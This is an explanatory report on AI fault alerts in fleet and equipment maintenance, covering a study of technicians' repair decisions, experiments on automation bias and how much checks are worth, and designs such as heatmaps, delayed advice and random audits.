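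Technicians with the tool cost the company $240 less per truck per year than those without it. Technicians who knew the true risks would have saved another $43, so the tool delivered 85% of the $283 that better decisions could have saved.

The dollar figures assume that a breakdown costs $5,000, the low end of the range the company considered reasonable. At the high end, $10,000, every amount doubles, so the published estimate is $240 to $480 per truck per year. For 700 trucks, that is $168,000 to $336,000 a year, before the price of the tool.

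Not all of this saving would appear in the company's accounts. The model's repair costs include the inconvenience of a missing part or a full workshop, estimated from the technicians' choices, so part of the saving comes from making repairs at more convenient times.

The company had bought the tool to catch trucks that were about to break down. In the simulations, all of the savings came from technicians making fewer repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, that increase equals about 8 extra breakdowns a year in a fleet of 700 trucks, on top of roughly 500.

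Harris and Yellen conclude that the tool was most useful when it raised no alert. Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of a breakdown by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks. In the earlier period, the average repair was worth making once the risk of a breakdown reached about 9%, so an error of that size was often enough to cause a needless repair. Such errors almost disappeared with the tool.

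The table above helps explain this. A truck without a high-severity alert had about a 1.4% chance of breaking down that week, far below the level at which a typical repair pays. A technician who saw a worrying fault code but no such alert therefore usually had good reason to wait. This situation was also much more common than an alert. In 10,000 truck-weeks, technicians made about 1,050 repairs, only about 96 of them in a week with a high-severity alert. Most of the avoidable repairs were therefore on trucks that the tool had not flagged as high risk, although some of those trucks had a medium-severity alert.

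The saving came from technicians who also changed how they handled unflagged trucks. Requiring them to confirm each alert would not produce this saving, because confirmation applies only to flagged trucks. The risk is that they relax too much about unflagged trucks, since nearly four in five breakdowns still came without a high-severity alert.

Technicians may also have made fewer repairs when they saw no alert because they were less afraid of being blamed for a breakdown. In an appendix on incentives, Harris and Yellen note that the company has given awards to technicians whose vehicles do well. A cautious technician might make too many repairs to avoid blame. With the tool, the lack of an alert gives the technician "cover" if the truck breaks down, because the software missed the problem too. The technician may then repair less without being any better at judging risk. Part of this change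 would probably appear in the model as a more accurate belief, because the technician behaves as if trucks without alerts had become safer.

### Were technicians right to ignore so many alerts?

In 63% of cases, no repair followed a high-severity alert in the same week. Technicians may have considered these alerts and had good reason to wait, or they may have overlooked or misunderstood them.

A rough calculation suggests that waiting was often sensible. At a precision of 14%, an immediate repair saves money only if it costs less than 14% of the cost of a breakdown, or $700 for a $5,000 breakdown. The average repair in the later period cost about $730 in parts and labour, so repairing every flagged truck would have roughly broken even. Technicians could do better by choosing the cheap repairs and the trucks with other signs of trouble, and costs varied enough to make this worthwhile. Harris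 and Yellen likewise argue that even a perfect yes-or-no alert would leave some decisions to the technician, because the right threshold depends on what the repair costs that week.

If a breakdown instead costs $10,000, or if the true precision is 22%, the average repair is clearly worth its cost. In that case, technicians who ignored 63% of the alerts were probably making too few repairs, unless full workshops and missing parts had raised the real cost of a repair well above $730.

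A technician with 30 to 60 trucks would receive only one or two high-severity alerts a week, which was probably manageable. But those alerts came alongside medium-severity alerts and hundreds of fault codes a day, and a technician who had learned to ignore the codes might have ignored an alert too.

The structural model seems at first to settle the matter in the technicians' favour. In the simulations, technicians with the tool made the wrong decision in only 1.5% of truck-weeks, compared with 4.3% without it, and most of the remaining errors cost little. However, high-severity alerts are rare too. Technicians left such an alert without a repair in about 1.7% of truck-weeks. An error rate of 1.5% across all truck-weeks could therefore hide many wrongly ignored alerts. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulations use the earlier repair costs.)

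Inattention is also hard to distinguish from variable repair costs in this model. Suppose technicians noticed only half of all signs of risk, and so responded half as strongly to them. Because the model assumes that they are right about the average risk, their weaker response would appear as more unexplained week-to-week variation in repair costs, not as an underestimate of the danger. The estimates for the later period show 42% more of this unexplained variation. Harris and Yellen attribute the increase to the pandemic, when a missing part could make a repair impossible. That is plausible, but some of it could be inattention.

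Overconfidence is another possibility. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement rather than underconfident in the AI. Truck technicians have far more relevant experience than people checking facts online, which could make their confidence better founded or just stronger.

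The data fit both careful and distracted technicians, so I can only guess which explanation is right. To find out, the company would have to ask technicians why they left each truck alone, or record whether they looked at it first.

### One company, before and after the pandemic

The estimate comes from comparing two periods at one company, with no similar fleet that went without PredictFix. Anything else that made technicians better at predicting breakdowns between early 2020 and 2022, such as more experience or changes in staff, would appear in the estimate as an effect of the tool. The earlier period ran only from September to March, while the later one included two summers, when engines are more likely to overheat. The model can adjust for differences in cost, but it cannot show what the technicians would have learned without the tool.

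The results also depend to some extent on how the researchers estimate beliefs. An earlier version of the study appeared in June 2023 in two doctoral theses, Harris's *Essays in Industrial Organization* and Yellen's *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics*. That version used a neural network to estimate beliefs and found that the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs, compared with 85% in the 2024 version. In both versions, the whole gain came from lower repair costs. The conference abstract in the American Economic Association's *Productivity and Competition Effects of AI* (2025) repeats the 85%. Harris (2025), a CV from July of that year, still lists the study as a working paper.

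The study's most important gap on verification is that the company tried only one arrangement, in which technicians received the alerts as advice. No group had to inspect a truck and confirm the alert before a repair, and no group of trucks went straight to the workshop after every alert. The study can therefore show how technicians with alerts performed compared with those without them, but not whether a compulsory check would have improved on either.

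Based on these figures, such a check seems worth testing. If an inspection confirmed 80% of real faults and cleared 90% of false alerts, as in the earlier invented example, it would be worth roughly $300 to $400 per high-severity alert under the cost rule at a precision of 14%, and less if the true precision is higher.

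## Do people who must confirm a machine's advice really check it?

A compulsory inspection at the truck fleet would be worth $300 to $400 per high-severity alert only if technicians really inspected the trucks. If they confirmed alerts after a glance, the company would pay for inspections and get little back. Psychologists call this problem automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, doctors and students.

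Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a technician might replace a pump bearing that an alert flagged as worn, without noticing that a loose sensor cable caused the odd reading. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A technician on a routine round might hear a gearbox grinding but walk on because the screen shows no alert. Making technicians confirm every alert can at best prevent commission errors.

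### Why people check less

A thorough check takes time and usually only confirms what the system reported. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always exposes a false alert, and a needless repair wastes two hours. If 70% of alerts are correct, checking saves an average of 36 minutes of repair work per alert. If 95% are correct, it saves only 6 minutes, which is less than the check takes. At that accuracy, a technician can sensibly repair every flagged item without checking. Skipping checks becomes a bias when people check less than the error rate and the consequences of an error justify.

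People rarely know a machine's error rate, so they judge it from experience, and each correct alert makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is. After n correct alerts in a row, it gives a 1 in n + 2 chance that the next one is wrong, which is 14% after 5 alerts and less than 5% after 20.

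Workshop experience can also mislead technicians. If a technician replaces a healthy bearing because of a false alert, the pump runs well afterwards and the repair looks successful. Unless somebody examines the old bearing, the technician will remember the alert as correct.

Small differences in effort also affect whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In maintenance, effort could favour either confirming or dismissing an alert. A busy technician will tend to confirm an alert if that takes one click and a dismissal needs a written explanation, but may prefer to dismiss it if confirming means an afternoon's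 work.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the best-known explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They linked automation bias to complacency, the failure to monitor automated equipment closely enough. In both cases, people shift their attention from the automated task to something else. The extent of the shift depends on the person, the situation and the system. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that instructions alone do not prevent them. If they are right, technicians with several jobs to do at once are most at risk.

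Competing tasks are not the only cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises research in which people with a single task also showed automation bias, and the bias grew as the advice became more complex to verify.

### Two experiments with a simulated life-support system

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured what people check before they accept a diagnosis. In a task resembling maintenance work, participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, they had to work out which of nine faults it was, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. They had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading, which stayed visible for 10 seconds. They also had two side tasks,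 including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

The first experiment involved 56 engineering students. After a training day, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. One group worked without help throughout. The other three groups had an automated aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. One version of the aid only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

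Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between versions of the aid. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 participants without an aid got it right.

Eleven of the 18 participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted it. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

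The aid was still useful overall. With it, participants diagnosed nearly all of the 18 earlier faults correctly, compared with 91% for the group without help. Even including the wrong diagnosis, participants with an aid were right about 98% of the time. A few commission errors can therefore be acceptable when the advice is otherwise good, unless the rare wrong diagnosis is also the dangerous one.

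In the second experiment, 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. The researchers varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final, wrong one, and whether participants had seen the aid fail at the start of the session. The table shows how many in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
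| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen the aid fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Only 2 of the 44 participants who had seen the aid fail once followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the groups that worked for longer, participants who had seen a failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92%. Those who had seen a failure kept checking this thoroughly even as their trust in the aid recovered.

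Participants did not make significantly more errors after a run of 20 correct diagnoses than after a run of 5, although by Laplace's rule they had much less reason to check. In the first experiment, they opened fewer readings over time, but they cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential. People do seem to check less, but two hours of correct advice did not make these students give up the essential checks. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits develop over months or years in real jobs, so a laboratory session may underestimate them.

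The second experiment also shows that people can look at a reading and miss what it means. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the participant had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted it, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen, including 3 who recalled a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been far below normal. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Only one participant knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

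An operator cannot rely on computer logs to prove that technicians check alerts. In the first experiment, a log of opened screens would have recorded a complete check for 11 of the 18 people who made the error.

In both experiments there was always a real fault, and when the aid was wrong, it identified the wrong fault. The results are therefore a better guide to how often a technician would replace the wrong part than to how often one would repair a healthy machine.

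### Does it help to warn people or to make them responsible?

Manzey and colleagues warned all their participants, so their experiments cannot show what a warning achieves. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared people who were warned with people who were not. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters filling two jobs. For each job, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

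One group received only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. The researchers recorded how long participants spent on each level of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened.

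The participants who had read about errors checked more than the first group, but those who had read about their responsibility did not. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to make better choices. Yet the warning about errors did not measurably improve choices, although the warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. Perhaps the extra checking was too slight to make a difference, or people opened more pages without looking for the right things. The sample was also too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect.

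The difference between the two messages fits the idea that people decide whether to check by weighing what they expect to gain. A warning about errors makes a wrong rating seem more likely. A statement about responsibility should work by making a mistake seem more serious, but a mistake has few consequences for a student choosing among imaginary applicants.

Other evidence suggests that feeling responsible can make people check more. *Check the box!* cites an earlier experiment in which people held responsible for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions. It also cites an experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so a second signature may add little. In that experiment, participants taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify did better than the control group. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion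 that instructions do not prevent automation bias, because instructions can reduce the bias without eliminating it.

People's incentives may matter more than notices about their duty. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies the usual incentives in experiments and workplaces as a cause of excessive reliance on AI, and cautions that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. Technicians are unlikely to face criticism for replacing a healthy part after an alert, but they probably will if they dismiss an alert shortly before a breakdown. Agreeing with the alert is therefore safer for them, even if it costs the company money.

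### Are experienced professionals less easily misled?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

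Wrong advice also harmed students more than the other participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants, students included. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points for both the students and the participants as a whole. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills compared 11 doctors with 10 medical students and found no significant difference in how they responded to two versions of a diagnostic aid, but a study that small could easily miss a real difference. They also cite a systematic review which found that both groups are prone to automation bias, novices more so.

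Warning professionals that a system is unreliable does not always stop them from following its bad advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after such a warning.

Wrong advice from a person can do the same damage as wrong advice from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. A technician who is given a colleague's diagnosis with a job may therefore need to be as wary of it as of an alert.

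There is also evidence that professionals are hard to mislead in their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did a task from their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none.

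These thirteen studies differ too much for a simple count to settle the question, and the mammogram experiment is a clear counterexample. This may be because rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement, and the radiologists had no further test available during the experiment. According to the survey, most of the studies with automation bias also involved predictions about the future, which are harder to assess. In maintenance, this would make a forecast of remaining useful life riskier to review than an alert about a fault that a technician can measure today.

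### Dismissing correct advice

People also reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. A technician under-relies on the system when they clear a truck that it correctly flagged as about to break down.

Under-reliance may be a more common problem than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that participants missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases, while the AI misled them in 1.7%. It also cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance, with large differences between settings.

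In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes but accepted some. They gained more from accepting correct advice than they lost from accepting wrong advice.

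The mistake a technician is likely to make depends on how often the alerts are correct. The life-support aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first error, so participants had good reason to expect another correct one. At the truck fleet, false alarms were common, and technicians left most high-severity alerts without a repair that week. A technician who gets used to false alarms may also stop checking, but will then dismiss alerts instead of confirming them.

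### The difference between an inspection and a click

None of these experiments tested maintenance technicians. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on turning old maintenance flowcharts into digital instructions, cites automation bias as a reason experts may accept a faulty conversion, but the research it relies on comes from other fields. To apply the experiments to a workshop, we therefore have to compare the technician's task with the laboratory task.

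The most important difference between checks is whether they produce new evidence. A radiologist reviewing an AI rating and an inspector reviewing a picture of a rail fastener on a screen both look at the same image the software analyzed. A technician who opens a housing, measures the play in a bearing or takes an oil sample gets information the software did not have.

In the earlier bearing example, 40% of the alerts pointed to a real fault. Suppose a technician who inspects a bearing confirms 80% of real faults and clears 90% of false alerts. The table compares this technician with one who inspects only half of the flagged bearings and confirms the rest without looking, and with one who confirms every alert without inspecting any.

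| What the technician does | Chance of a real fault if confirmed | Chance of a real fault if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects every flagged bearing | 84% | 13% |
| Inspects half and confirms the rest unseen | 52% | 13% |
| Confirms every alert unseen | 40% | No bearing is cleared |

An inspection separates the faulty bearings from the healthy ones. When the technician confirms every alert, the chance of a fault stays at 40%, so the signature gives the operator no more information than the alert did.

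A desk review falls between the two. An analyst who studies the vibration chart behind an alert may know that a crew worked on the pump yesterday or that its cable is faulty, and this is new evidence. But a misleading vibration may mislead the analyst and the software in the same way.

When a technician confirms an alert without inspecting the item, the effect is the same as repairing it immediately, so the check loses value in proportion to how often this happens. With the invented costs used earlier and a precision of 15%, an inspection was worth up to 555 per alert. If the technician inspects only half of the items, that value falls to about 278. At a precision of 80%, immediate repair is the cheapest choice, so a technician who confirms everything makes cheaper decisions than one who inspects carefully. The operator then loses only the time it pays for inspections that nobody carries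 out.

The records become less reliable in either case. Of the 100 flagged bearings, the technician who inspects only half would confirm 69 on average, although only 40 have a fault. If the operator counts every confirmation as a correct alert, it will estimate the system's precision at 69% instead of 40%. Faults too early to see lower the estimate, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the records alone whether they do.

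A technician can physically inspect a part and still miss the evidence. The inspectors on the Boeing 737 test panels noticed only about half of the cracked rivets, even though they had no automated advice to distract them. A visibly broken bearing is hard to overlook, but a technician who expects to find nothing, or who has already decided to replace the part, could miss slight wear.

Physical inspection is also more tempting to skip because it takes more effort. In the first life-support experiment, participants opened 98% of the readings they needed to verify the simplest faults. For the most complex faults, they also had to operate the controls and watch what happened, and they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Most participants using the most automated aid still looked at the readings for these faults but tended not to operate the controls. The workshop equivalent would be a technician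 who studies the chart but never opens the housing, which is the only part of the check that could have produced new evidence.

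## Which ways of arranging the check make it cheaper or more accurate?

If people skip checks that take effort, a designer can make the check easier to do or harder to skip. Researchers have tested both approaches, though seldom on working maintenance technicians. A design is useful only if the technician and the system do better together than either does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 comparisons from more than 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small gap. Pairs gained when people were better at the task than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the review, the losses came in decision tasks, while pairs gained when they created content.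 Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

Confirming an alert is a decision task, so these results suggest that adding a technician's check may make decisions worse. They match the earlier bearing example with costly failures, in which the system did better alone than with a technician checking its alerts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also found a similar pattern with generative AI when they combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies, and AI agents did most of the reviewing;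 the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the finding is encouraging for physical inspection, where the technician collects evidence that the sensors could not.

### Explanations that shorten the check

An explanation might show which sensor readings raised the risk score, or mark the suspicious part of a picture. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the effort of solving the problem themselves or accepting the advice. An explanation should therefore help only if it makes the advice much easier to check.

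In the earlier example where 95% of alerts were correct, a 10-minute check saved an average of only 6 minutes of repair work. An explanation that cut the check to 3 minutes would make it worth doing, but one that took 10 minutes to understand would not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five online studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route ran through a wall.

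In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer, presumably because following a coloured line is much quicker than solving a large maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. In another version, which only 15 people tried, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

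In these mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong explanation, but a maintenance system can give a sensible explanation for a false alert. For example, if a loose cable distorts a vibration signal, the explanation will correctly point to the vibration sensor but won't help the technician find the cable.

An experiment at the University of Toronto used a task closer to maintenance work and found no benefit. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid suggested an answer, which was wrong in 8 of 48 trials. Each student used four versions of the display: one without an explanation, one with the weight the aid had given each sensor reading, one with the if-then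 rules behind its answer, and one with both.

None of the explanations significantly changed how often students judged the component correctly, accepted correct suggestions or rejected wrong ones. Nor did they change the students' trust, workload or response time. One likely reason is that the explanations saved little work. Even when the display revealed that the aid had relied on the wrong reading, students still had to read five sensor values from graphs, compare them with thresholds and average the resulting probabilities. The experiment was also small, with only two wrong suggestions per display for each student. Students who saw the weights judged the components slightly better, and a larger experiment might have confirmed that difference.

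### When a heatmap helps

A simple explanation greatly improved workers' performance in a factory inspection task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens electronics plant in Switzerland. Each worker judged pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, shown next to a picture of a sound board. Everyone saw an AI-generated quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked the suspected defect.

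| | Defects found | Balanced accuracy | Errors in 200 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 88.6% | about 13 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% | about 3 |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 95.6% | 5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of sound boards that they approved. The error counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

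Workers who saw only the score made more errors than the AI would have made alone, nearly all by overruling a correct score. With a heatmap, a worker could compare the marked spot with the defect-free board and decide whether it showed a defect. The heatmap added no time, as both groups spent about 5 seconds on each picture.

Workers with heatmaps overruled 97% of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 86% for those without. But the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether heatmaps help people catch its mistakes. Unlike a technician who only confirms alerts, the workers judged every board, so they could find defects the AI had missed.

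Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, because the radiologists raised fewer false alarms. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 51% of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 58% for those without. Each radiologist saw only about five wrong scores, so the difference may be due to chance. Or heatmaps may make wrong scores more convincing when the marked spot is hard to judge by eye. A faint shadow on a lung is harder to confirm than a missing component on a circuit board.

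It can be hard to say whether a person working with an AI beats the AI alone. With or without heatmaps, the radiologists found 90% of the lesions, compared with 71% for the AI alone, but they raised many more false alarms. For equipment whose failure is very expensive, finding more faults could be worth the extra false alarms.

People may also need to learn whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 review. Where participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, human–AI pairs scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner alone. Where they got both explanations and answers, pairs tended to beat the better partner by about 0.3 standard deviations, but this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and is compatible with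 no gain. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

For a technician, feedback would mean hearing what the workshop found inside the part they removed. This may take weeks, and Berger and colleagues caution that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

If a vendor claims that its alerts are explainable, a buyer should ask what the explanation lets a technician inspect, and how long that takes compared with a full diagnosis. The buyer should also ask for a comparison of technicians with and without the explanation, on a set of alerts that includes false ones. A rise in the share of alerts that technicians accept is weak evidence that the explanation helps, because they may be accepting more false alerts too.

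### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also hold back the advice until the person has thought about the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

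When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. With the three designs that delayed the suggestion, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. Without any AI, the share on the same questions was 49%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that deciding first worked better than waiting.

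Across all the questions, however, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the delaying designs, almost the same as the 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the delaying designs, compared with about 72% without them. By this rough estimate, the designs improve overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. Many maintenance alerts are wrong more often than that, but technicians who expect false alerts may behave differently from people judging meals.

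Participants found the delaying designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so an operator that relies on user ratings may choose the less effective design. People who enjoy demanding mental work were the main ones to benefit on the full task of naming both ingredients.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two other tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", to add friction and encourage people to question automated advice. The argument is mainly ethical. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer to a machine against evidence they have seen give up a judgement they have a duty to make.

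In maintenance, deciding before seeing the AI's advice could take far more than 30 seconds, because the technician would have to make a full diagnosis every time. The advice is also hard to hide. An analyst who receives only flagged charts knows the software flagged each one. To hide this, the operator would have to mix in unflagged charts, and adding 100 of them to the charts for the 100 flagged bearings would double the analyst's work.

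In a cheaper version, the operator would tell the technician which pump to examine but withhold the suspected fault until the technician had written down their findings. The technician would then have to search the whole pump instead of one seal. The Boeing 737 inspectors missed about half of the cracked rivets in that kind of search, so the operator might let the technician look again after revealing the suspected fault.

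### Diagnostic aids that slow people down

A diagnostic aid should save time by telling the technician what to test first. Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu (2024), in *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, measured this at Penn State University with a model of the circuit that senses whether the door of a computer-controlled machine tool is closed. Four of the circuit's nine parts were faulty. The participants, who were students with no relevant experience rather than technicians, tested parts with a multimeter and replaced the faulty ones.

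One group followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of tests. Another used an "AI" aid that listed a probability of failure for each part. A third group, recruited later, worked without an aid.

| | Fault tree | AI aid | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 477 seconds | 563 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Parts tested | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Sound parts replaced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Workload score | 6.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

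The group with the AI aid took about 45% longer than the group with no aid. The differences in workload and in needless replacements were not statistically significant. Shin and colleagues conclude that such an aid may improve productivity by reducing the number of diagnosis attempts, but in their experiment the people without an aid made the fewest attempts.

The result is weak evidence about a good AI aid, because this one made no real predictions. The researchers assigned its probabilities at random, but ensured that anyone who followed them would test eight parts, as many as with the fault tree. People without an aid spent about as long on each part as the fault-tree group, just under a minute, and finished sooner because they happened to need fewer tests. An aid that ranked the four faulty parts first would require only four tests.

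The AI aid in the experiment gave poor advice and still required extra reading and clicking, which Shin and colleagues estimate added 2.65 seconds per test, or about 21 seconds in all. They also calculate that listing two parts at a time instead of nine would save 8.4 seconds and reduce memory load by 15%, but they have not tested this on people.

### Choosing which alerts to check

The designs described so far apply to every alert, but an operator could instead inspect only the alerts where an inspection is worth most. The argument for this is mostly arithmetic, supported by experiments from other settings.

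Suppose the system's scores divide the 100 flagged bearings into 40 high-confidence alerts, of which 32 are real faults, and 60 low-confidence alerts, of which 8 are real. As before, a repair costs 1,000 and a failure 8,000, and the technician confirms 80% of real faults and clears 90% of false alerts. An inspection costs 200.

| What the operator does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Inspects all 100 bearings | 122,000 |
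| Repairs all 100 without inspection | 100,000 |
| Repairs the 40 high-confidence bearings and inspects the other 60 | 76,400 |

Inspecting the low-confidence group saves money because most of those bearings are healthy, but inspecting the high-confidence group loses money, as in the earlier example with 80% precision.

The range of precision in which an inspection is the cheapest choice also depends on what a failure costs:

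| Cost of a failure | Ignore the alert if its precision is below | Inspect between | Repair at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 18% | 18% and 54% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 5% and 30% | 30% |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% and 6.5% | 6.5% |

A technician who misses one fault in five is a weak safeguard for the most critical equipment if a failure costs 50,000. The operator should repair such equipment on fairly weak evidence, without waiting for a technician to confirm the fault, and use inspections for alerts that it would otherwise ignore. A more reliable inspection would make checking worthwhile in more cases.

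All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that alerts with a stated 80% chance of a fault are right about 80% of the time. An operator that repairs high-confidence items without checking them first can still test this by opening a random sample of the parts it removes.

### Random audits and planted faults

Selective checking misses faults that the system never flagged. The operator can estimate how many there are by inspecting a random sample of unflagged equipment. In the bearing example, 10 of the 900 unflagged bearings are faulty. If a technician who recognises 80% of faults inspects 50 of the 900, the chance of finding none of the faulty ones is nearly two in three.

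Larger samples are more informative but cost more. If 300 audits found no faults, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged bearings had a fault that a technician would recognise. At 200 each, those audits would cost 60,000. Spreading them over many months would be cheaper, as would having technicians look at an unflagged bearing whenever they are already working on a machine.

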